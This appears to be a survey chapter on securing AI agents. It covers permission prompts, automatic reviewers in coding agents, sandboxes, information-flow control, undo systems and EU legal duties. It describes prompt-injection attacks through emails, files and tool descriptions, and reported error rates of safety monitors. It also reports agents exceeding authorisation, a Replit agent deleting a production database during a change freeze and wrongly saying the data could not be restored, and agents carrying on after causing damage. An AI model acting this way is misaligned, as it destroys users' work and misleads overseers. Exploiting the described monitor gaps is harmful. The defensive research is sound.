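The four broad categories may also have led people to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required, while an "allow" rule would have let the purchase of the lounge pass go through. A rule with a spending limit or a list of approved recipients might have settled more cases in advance. But broad categories can't fully explain the choice, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have had no downside. Keeping their options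 open was still reasonable, because they didn't know which actions were coming.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone with an "ask" rule for outgoing communication approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. The study counted this call as overreach, but many travellers would be glad of it. Yan had also asked participants beforehand how they wanted the assistant to handle similar actions. Judged by those preferences, the results under rules were not reliably worse than under automatic review.

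Participants worked through a fictional day in about 11 minutes, so nobody risked money or embarrassment. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar in the original sample. The study gives good reason to doubt that broad rules protect people by themselves, but it did not test narrow rules. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules after detecting a pattern, such as always allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients.

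### Predicting what the user would choose

Software could also learn from a user's past decisions and answer some permission prompts itself. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to each make permission decisions for 20 requests to an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data the assistant asked for, participants could choose to always share it, share it once, withhold it once or never share it. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did not need.

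The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions. It gave a language model the person's earlier choices, age, education and attitude to privacy, along with suggestions based on people who had decided similarly. It correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. It would have shared 15.2 per cent of the data that people wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8 per cent of what they wanted to share.

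About 69 per cent of the decisions were to share, so a program that shared everything would have been right that often. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the prediction program was only 66.9 per cent accurate, although it did withhold some data. When it was given the person's choices from one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent.

In 100 decisions with the same mix, the full program would wrongly share about five pieces of data and wrongly withhold about ten. Withholding data usually means a prompt or a delay for the user, but nobody can take back a passport number sent to the wrong company. When the program answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered just 25.9 per cent of the decisions, so the user would still have to make the other three-quarters.

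The program's accuracy varied widely around these averages. It made no mistakes for about one person in eight, but was right only 49 per cent of the time for one person whose choices varied a lot between subjects. It also withheld payment details in 87.5 per cent of the cases in which people wanted to share them, so it would be nearly useless for the mail agent's bills.

Even these results somewhat overstate how well the program predicts people's decisions, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" decisions. More than half of the participants' answers applied to one occasion only, and those are probably harder to predict. A program that predicted perfectly would also copy people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time.

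### Automatic review in coding agents

Automatic review does not have to imitate a particular user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewing model compares each proposed action with the user's messages and a list of dangerous behaviour, such as deleting shared data or sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. The software allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and anything covered by the user's own narrow rules.
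2. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the current project.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, which first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only if the quick answer is to block.
4. If the model blocks the action, the software gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

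The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The developers removed the agent's explanations so that it could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed web pages and other tool results because they may contain hidden instructions.

Codex reviews fewer actions because its agent works in a sandbox and the reviewer judges only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's staff, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so only three interrupted a person.

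The two companies published these error rates in spring 2026:

| Company | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary actions by staff's agents | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| Anthropic | 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Staff's requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
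| OpenAI | Invented prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The 17 per cent is the most informative figure because it comes from real cases, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. OpenAI's figure for prompt injection excludes attacks that delete or alter data, and including them lowers the share caught from 99.3 to 90.2 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the extra misses were not serious.

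Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how well people would do instead. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, and replaced the command in one approval prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts.

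This is strong evidence that tired people are a poor safeguard. But the testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, and programmers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. The dangers in the experiment were also obvious, and the published results don't compare how often people and auto mode blocked harmless commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to important systems.

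Another of its tests shows that a reviewer's benefit depends on how often attacks succeed without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time with no permission checks, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The reviewer in Codex made a bigger difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

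### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher error rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but leave out details such as exactly which files or servers the agent may change. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation.

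Part of the reason is that 36.8 per cent of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. But the reviewer also missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Ordinary users also leave out details, but nobody has measured how often this makes their requests similarly ambiguous. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.

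A reviewer can also miss harm that does not appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file determines what it does. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent reads. This protects it from hidden instructions but can also prevent it from seeing a dangerous script.

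The researchers tested this with 102 tasks in which the requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers had replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with one from OpenAI, so this figure reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. They then tested their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, sends a list of the changes to a reviewing model, and undoes them if the model rejects them. Harm fell to 6.9 per cent of tasks, and Caper blocked only 2.0 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with harmless tools.

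When a reviewing model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless tasks. Observation therefore seems to help mainly by letting the reviewer approve safe commands. An attacker could write a script that detects the trial run and delays any harm until afterwards, but the researchers did not test this. The method also works only for actions the software can undo, so it could not test the mail agent's payments.

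### How widely automatic review is used

The survey by Wang and colleagues, with data up to April 2026, found no deployed system that used a model to check actions against the user's request. That was at best barely true then and is clearly out of date now. Anthropic had already introduced the feature as a research preview for one type of subscription (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and Ji and colleagues had tested it by early April. OpenAI released its reviewer for Codex in late April. Cursor, another popular coding agent, then added one, and its documentation listed it as the default by 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). The documentation describes the reviewer as a best-effort safeguard, not a firm security boundary.

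Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Automatic review has moved from an experiment to a normal way of running an agent, although no company has published what share of its users keep the default.

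Some users may have switched to automatic review without meaning to. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-ticked box that appeared beside a request to approve one command. A reply confirmed that clicking "Run" with the box ticked switched the user's general setting to automatic review, and conceded that this was not clear enough about consent. The study of dark patterns found that people often overlook pre-ticked boxes.

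Automatic review is also moving into general apps, but its published error rates come almost entirely from programming. There, a project's history often lets people recover from a bad edit, and commands follow known patterns. An office manager's agent sends letters and pays suppliers, which may be harder to undo. A reviewer can recognise a command that deletes a database, but a payment to a false account looks like any other payment unless the software has a record of where the account number came from.

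## Limits enforced by software and their cost to users

Some defences keep working after an attacker has fooled the model and the manager has stopped reading prompts, because ordinary code enforces them. They limit what an agent can reach, where data can go, or how soon an action becomes final. On a widely used benchmark, the strictest defences stopped every attack but also blocked many legitimate tasks.

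### Least privilege

Under least privilege, software checks only whether the agent has permission for an action. The agent's reasons don't matter, so the limit works against mistakes as well as attacks.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a product with an AI agent from Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Those instructions were only text given to the model, and the agent's permissions still let it change the database. Lemkin wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that Replit's system told him it could not restore the data, but that the restore worked.

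Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post that NDTV reprinted. Fortune (2025) reports that the company then separated development databases from production ones, improved its restore function, and began developing a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases applies the principle of least privilege. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

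The next year, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the assistant worked as intended, but that separate code failed to check whether the email address someone supplied belonged to the account before the system sent a password-reset link to it. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the total affected at 20,225 people and dates the breach to 17 April, six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower, since Meta told Nebraska that its count for that state was an upper bound.

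Meta has an interest in blaming a bug instead of its AI, but the two explanations are compatible. Strangers could talk to an assistant that could start a password reset, and no code confirmed that they owned the account. A stricter model might have refused some of them, but a working address check would have stopped them regardless of how the model responded. Account owners got no prompt to approve or refuse the reset. The attackers told others that their method failed on accounts with a second login step, so that step did protect some owners.

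Permissions can also fall between full access and none. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings for folders in Claude Cowork: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A mail agent that could read and write but not delete could not erase a year of correspondence. But least privilege can't prevent misuse of permissions that the task requires. To forward one contract, the mail agent has to be able to read and send mail, and those permissions are all an attacker needs to steal other messages.

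### Sandboxes

A sandbox checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a network. In Claude Code, the sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project, but blocks the network by default. Zed, a code editor, has similar default rules and also protects the project's version history.

Users get fewer permission requests because the agent can work freely inside these limits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Cursor reported in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of their remaining requests were for internet access. These are the companies' own figures for different products, and they don't measure whether users judged the remaining requests any better.

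A sandbox can also protect against a mistake by the user. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine steps, a request to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and network connections would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

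Software-enforced limits can have gaps. Claude Cowork's sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox had checked the destination but not whose account it was, so Anthropic added that check. Some tools may also run outside a sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not its file-editing tools or connections to outside services.

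Zhong and colleagues found a poorly fitting sandbox in 41 of their 290 reports of file misuse. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and others let agents delete project files. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside, and the researchers conclude that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Users can turn off other protections too. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

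One approach is to set limits that users cannot override. NVIDIA advises companies to block changes to certain sensitive files even if the user approves them. Anthropic likewise wants administrators to set fixed limits for office workers. Enforcing limits can also cause problems. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and became unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside it.

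### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

A sandbox can't distinguish a contract sent to the firm's lawyer from one sent to a thief, because both leave through the same mail server. Information-flow control can tell them apart if it has a record of where the decision to send came from and who may read the document.

Recent designs combine it with the programmer Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A planning model calls tools but does not read untrusted text, while an isolated model reads that text but has no tools. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the planning model turns the user's request into a program, and nothing the tools return can change the plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time.

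FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. If the software derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both are, and

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

For example, if the manager, the lawyer and a supplier may read a contract, and the manager, the lawyer and the bookkeeper may read a note, only the manager and the lawyer may read a summary of both.

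Suppose the manager asks the mail agent to forward a contract that a supplier sent this morning, and types the lawyer's address. The supplier's email also contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to somebody else. A system like FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. The software labels the manager's request as trusted and passes it to the planning model, which asks to read the morning's mail.
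2. The mail tool returns the messages. The software labels their text and attachments as untrusted and stores them under variable names. The planning model sees those names and any trusted details, such as a sender's address that the mail server has verified.
3. The planning model asks to send the supplier's attachment, by its variable name, to the lawyer. It has not read the hidden instruction, so it can't follow it.
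4. The software checks the labels. The decision to send and the lawyer's address both came from trusted text, so it allows the action even though the attachment is untrusted.
5. The software replaces the variable name with the contract and sends it.

The lawyer did not already have access to the contract. The software can still allow it to be forwarded because a trusted request suggests that the manager meant to share it. If the planning model had read the email before deciding, the software would allow the contract to go only to people who already had access.

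Some tasks depend on what a message contains. When the manager wants the contract forwarded only if it raises prices, the isolated model can read the contract and answer yes or no. The policy can let the planning model see that answer because it is too short to carry an instruction, though the supplier's hidden text could still make it wrong. The planning model can instead open the email itself, but the software then treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks actions such as payments.

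Flow control therefore protects the agent's actions better than its answers. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the isolated model return an empty summary. The design also treats the user and tool descriptions as trusted, so it would not stop a prompt that an attacker persuaded the user to paste, or an attack like the one Invariant Labs hid in a tool's description.

Information can also escape without anyone copying it. If an agent sends an email only when an account balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance even if the text doesn't mention it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL blocks this simple leak but misses a version that depends on a step the program skips. FIDES does not try to track such leaks. Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are correct, but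 the proof can't establish that somebody chose the right labels.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and the chat service Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and later versions have more than 900. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and hides the attacker's instructions where outside text would normally appear, such as in an email. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The benchmark measures how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

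Costa and colleagues obtained these results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The completion rates are simple averages of the four settings when no attack was under way:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50.0% |

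Hiding text from the planning model was not enough, because the model could still open it. With the checks, FIDES stopped every attack and completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks, but far fewer than an agent with no protection. Completion fell especially sharply in banking, from 98.8 to 52.5 per cent, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. A better model recovered some of the loss. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

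The zero also depends on two choices by Costa and colleagues. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which the researchers excluded after examining them by hand. Some of the attacks they excluded had been blocked, and others did things the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real office doesn't know in advance where an attacker will hide instructions, so its system would have to treat more data as untrusted and would probably complete fewer tasks.

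Results from 2026 show that software limits still greatly reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *SPA* (2026), flow control reduced successful attacks from four to zero in 949 runs, but cut completed tasks from 53 to 29 per cent. The software rejected about half of the plans, usually because they passed text from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Few attacks succeeded on this benchmark even without flow control, because the system plans before it reads outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's drawbacks as comparatively modest. However, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on. Their own agent completed about as many as CaMeL did without those checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

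AgentDojo's fixed attacks are also becoming too easy to stop. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped all the fixed attacks, but 8.2 per cent of the new ones succeeded. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, so a defence without guarantees can prevent as many tasks from being completed as flow control does. New wording should affect FIDES less, because its checks depend on where text came from. But a benchmark built from a few simulated offices can't show how many real tasks would fail. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026). Flow control is likely to have trouble with those instructions.

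Researchers are trying to reduce these losses. Labels tend to spread because the software treats everything a model has read as an influence on what it wrote. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced the output. In a test with a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and kept nearly all of those on attacks, but it missed a real influence in 3.9 per cent of runs, so the labelling becomes less certain. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent find a permitted alternative after the software blocks an action. In one group of tests, it completed 69 to 77 per cent of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36 to 45 per cent for a version of FIDES. Those tests used other benchmarks, so the figures don't supersede the AgentDojo results.

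### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to flow control. An ordinary agent completes more tasks partly because the test lets it act without asking anyone, while many real products require approval for consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted the approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo. They also tested Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

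| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with flow control | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

The best argument for flow control as a usability feature is that it removes prompts when the software can show that an action follows the rules. On a second benchmark, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. But the users in that benchmark only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to decide anything based on a stranger's text.

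Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole message, so an email listing ten jobs needs one endorsement instead of ten approvals. However, endorsement makes the entire message trusted, including any hidden text, so a user who sees only a harmless list could also authorise an attacker's instruction. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks, and left the design of the prompt to future work. That assumption is optimistic, given how often people approved unsafe actions in the experiments with approval prompts.

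### Actions that users can undo

Undo is useful when software can't tell in advance whether an action is harmful. YoloFS, the file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes for the user to review, and the agent cannot accept them itself. The file system puts new and changed files in a separate store and uses a map to show the agent the changed versions. It also logs each change and takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can return to an earlier point. Going back doesn't erase the log, so the user can still see what went wrong.

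Programmers can undo edits with version control systems such as Git, but these do not cover files outside the project, and an agent can delete the stored history. Other recent systems, including AgentFS and DeltaBox, can restore an agent's files, but according to Zhong and colleagues, they do not show what each command changed or control which files the agent may use. The extra protection in YoloFS added little time. In one large programming job, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 seconds to accept more than 100,000 files at the end.

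YoloFS also makes "don't ask again" safer by applying the answer to a file or folder instead of a command, which avoids the kind of broad approval that Codex offered for its editing tool. Users can still grant too much access, because permission for a folder covers everything in it unless they add exceptions.

The user also has to recognise the damage. In one of the tests where the agent accepted hidden damage, an installation script had replaced a project's settings, and only someone who knew that the old settings mattered would have rejected the change. Agents' own accounts are of limited help. In 68 per cent of the misuse reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Lemkin was told that his restore function would not work when it did, so the software should show users directly what they can recover.

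### Who decides what the agent may do

Kolluri and colleagues say that flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general, because it does not stop the model from misunderstanding a task. Costa and colleagues give an example from AgentDojo in which a user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts, but the software had hidden the descriptions. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for, and this broke no rule.

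Even within security, people have to write the rules. For FIDES, the researchers wrote code to label what each tool returned, chose policies for the tools, and adjusted the planning model's instructions by hand. A small firm would probably rely on its supplier's defaults, which may not match what it considers confidential. Neither Costa and colleagues nor Kolluri and colleagues tested whether ordinary users could choose these settings or understand why an action was blocked. The manager, told that "untrusted data" had influenced a payment, might still not know whether to make it.

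How users phrase requests also affects how well they are protected. When *AutoDojo* attacked an undefended banking agent, 66.7 per cent of attacks succeeded if the user had left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9 per cent if the user had specified the task fully. A precise request leaves fewer decisions for outside text to influence but takes more effort to write, and saving that effort is a large part of why people use agents.

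Software limits therefore let people make judgements earlier and less often. This is usually an improvement, because someone can choose a limit once, with time to think and perhaps expert help. But a bad choice also does more harm, as when one missing check at Meta exposed thousands of accounts. The firm could have its bank send the mail agent's payments only to account numbers that the manager has confirmed by telephone. No email could then redirect a payment to a new account, even if it convinced the agent, but the manager would have to make a call before paying each new supplier.

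## Design methods and legal duties

Human-centred design means studying the people who will use a system and testing it with them throughout its development. It can show whether a protection, such as a phone call before paying each new supplier, works well enough to justify the trouble. European law will require some similar work, but only for AI systems classed as high-risk, and not before December 2027.

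### Designing with users and attackers in mind

Ordinary usability tests check whether people can do their work. Security tests also need an attacker. A team building the mail agent could proceed as follows:

1. Study the users and their setting. The team watches office managers pay invoices, and learns that they often approve payments on a phone between meetings.
2. Derive security requirements. "Payments must be safe" is too vague to test. A better requirement is that no money goes to a new account until someone has confirmed the number by telephone.
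3. Build the protection. The software holds any payment to a new account and shows which email supplied the number.
4. Test it with users under attack. Managers work through a day's mail that includes a forged invoice, and the team explains the deception afterwards.
5. Revise the design. If some managers call the telephone number printed on the forged invoice, the team changes the software to show one from a supplier list that the agent cannot edit.

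Barletta, Calvano and colleagues propose a similar process in *Assessing Usability and Cybersecurity of AI Systems through the Human-Centered Design*. The design team starts with surveys, interviews and observation, and turns the findings into security requirements. It ranks possible features by user feedback and a threat analysis, tests the design with users, and then trains and supports them. HCI, cybersecurity, and ethics and law have equal importance, and each contributes its own measurements and methods. Barletta and colleagues describe the approach as theoretical and have yet to define practical criteria or validate it on real systems.

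Treating usability, legal compliance and security as equally important helps teams that would otherwise add security at the end. It is safer to set a minimum for each than to average them, because a system that scored nine out of ten for usability, nine for legal compliance and zero for security would still average six. Barletta and colleagues also call people the weakest link and expect AI to compensate for their limitations. That view doesn't account well for prompt injection, where the attacker deceives the AI first.

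### What to measure

The experiments on approval prompts and compromised assistants suggest five measurements that a team could take:

| Measurement | What the team counts |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of legitimate tasks that people finish correctly |
| Unsafe approvals | Share of unsafe requests that people approve |
| Wrongly refused actions | Share of legitimate actions that people or the software refuse |
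| Attacks noticed | Share of attacks that people report and describe correctly, plus false alarms in sessions without an attack |
| Time and workload | Time per decision and per day, and ratings on a standard workload scale |

The team needs all five, because a design can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, software that refuses every request has no unsafe approvals but is unusable. Small tests can also mislead. If none of 20 participants approves a forged invoice, the true approval rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. If none of 60 approves it, the limit is about 5 per cent.

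A simple formula combines several of the measurements. Let *q* be the share of requests that are unsafe, *u* the share of those that people approve, and *r* the share of legitimate requests they refuse. If an unsafe approval costs *L* on average, a wrongful refusal costs *C*, and the time spent on each decision costs *T*, the expected cost per request is

*quL* + (1 − *q*)*rC* + *T*

If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, a wrongful refusal takes two minutes to sort out, and the manager's time is worth €30 an hour, Hossain and colleagues' ledger costs about €200 more in time and refusals per 1,000 requests than their plain prompt. Over those requests, it prevents an average of 0.31 unsafe approvals, so it is worth using if an unsafe approval costs more than about €650. A team should replace these numbers with its own.

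An insecure system can score well on a satisfaction survey, because people who never discover an attack do not complain about it, as the enjoyment ratings in HAT-Lab suggest. A team that chose its design by survey score alone might therefore pick the version in which people noticed the fewest attacks. Satisfaction still matters, since people turn off protections that annoy them, but the standard definition of usability that Barletta and colleagues use also includes effectiveness and efficiency.

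### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components. The second is systems intended for particular uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* page lists all eight areas for German companies.

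These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

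Three articles matter most here, and the amendment did not change their wording. Article 9 covers risk management by the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must look for risks throughout a system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. This order is consistent with the early research on usable security. Providers must also consider what those organisations are likely to know, and test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. One threshold could be a limit on unsafe approvals, although the article does not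 require this.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
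- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The duty on automation bias is weak if a provider can meet it with a warning, since one-time warnings had little effect in HAT-Lab or in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. However, the article also requires effective oversight, which a provider could hardly claim if its own tests showed people approving half of all unsafe requests. The stop button has to work through software, because an agent may ignore a typed instruction to stop, but even a software stop cannot reverse a payment already made.

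Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection or memory poisoning, but the general duty probably covers both. It sets no acceptable attack success rate, so a provider cannot tell from the text whether 2 per cent is low enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

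Under the amending law, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Article 14's oversight requirements still apply separately, so an agent could meet the security rules but fail on oversight because people don't understand its approval prompts.

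### Which everyday assistants fall outside

An assistant that only sorts mail, arranges meetings, compares fares or pays routine bills is not normally classified as high-risk. This is true even if it can lose the firm's money, because the classification depends mainly on the provider's intended use. Under the amending law, systems used only for user assistance or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

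Software can become high-risk when its purpose changes. Choosing a job candidate, as people did in one HAT-Lab task, falls within the employment category of high-risk uses. If a supplier limited an agent to correspondence and a firm used it to rank job applicants, the firm itself could take on a provider's duties.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Some popular assistants would therefore be high-risk unless their makers clearly limited them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that adding human review does not take a system out of the high-risk class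 under the draft. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the draft, EPD expected the final version by the end of 2026.

Since August 2026, providers of AI systems, including everyday assistants, have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* says that this duty does not cover internal assistants used by properly trained staff, or tools that only help a person who sends the final reply. A mail agent that answers suppliers by itself would probably need a notice saying that an AI wrote the message, but suppliers could not learn from the notice whether an attacker had influenced it.

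Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The firm could probably comply by giving the manager suitable training, even if the manager still could not recognise a forged payment request.

### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It covers the mail agent because business mail contains names, addresses and other personal data. The firm is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the agent's supplier is often a processor working on the firm's behalf. The GDPR does not cover someone who uses an assistant for purely personal or household matters, though it still applies to the company providing the service.

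Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build in suitable safeguards from the start, and the default settings must limit how much personal data the system collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. An agent that needs suppliers' contact details to pay invoices therefore has no obvious reason to store a remark about the manager's illness. Expiry dates on stored data and a separate memory for each task would help the firm comply.

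Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. Depending on the risk, this includes protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their systems, restoring access to data after an incident, and regularly testing the protections. These duties are useful because they already apply, but they protect only personal data, so the theft of a price list that identifies nobody could ruin a negotiation without breaching them.

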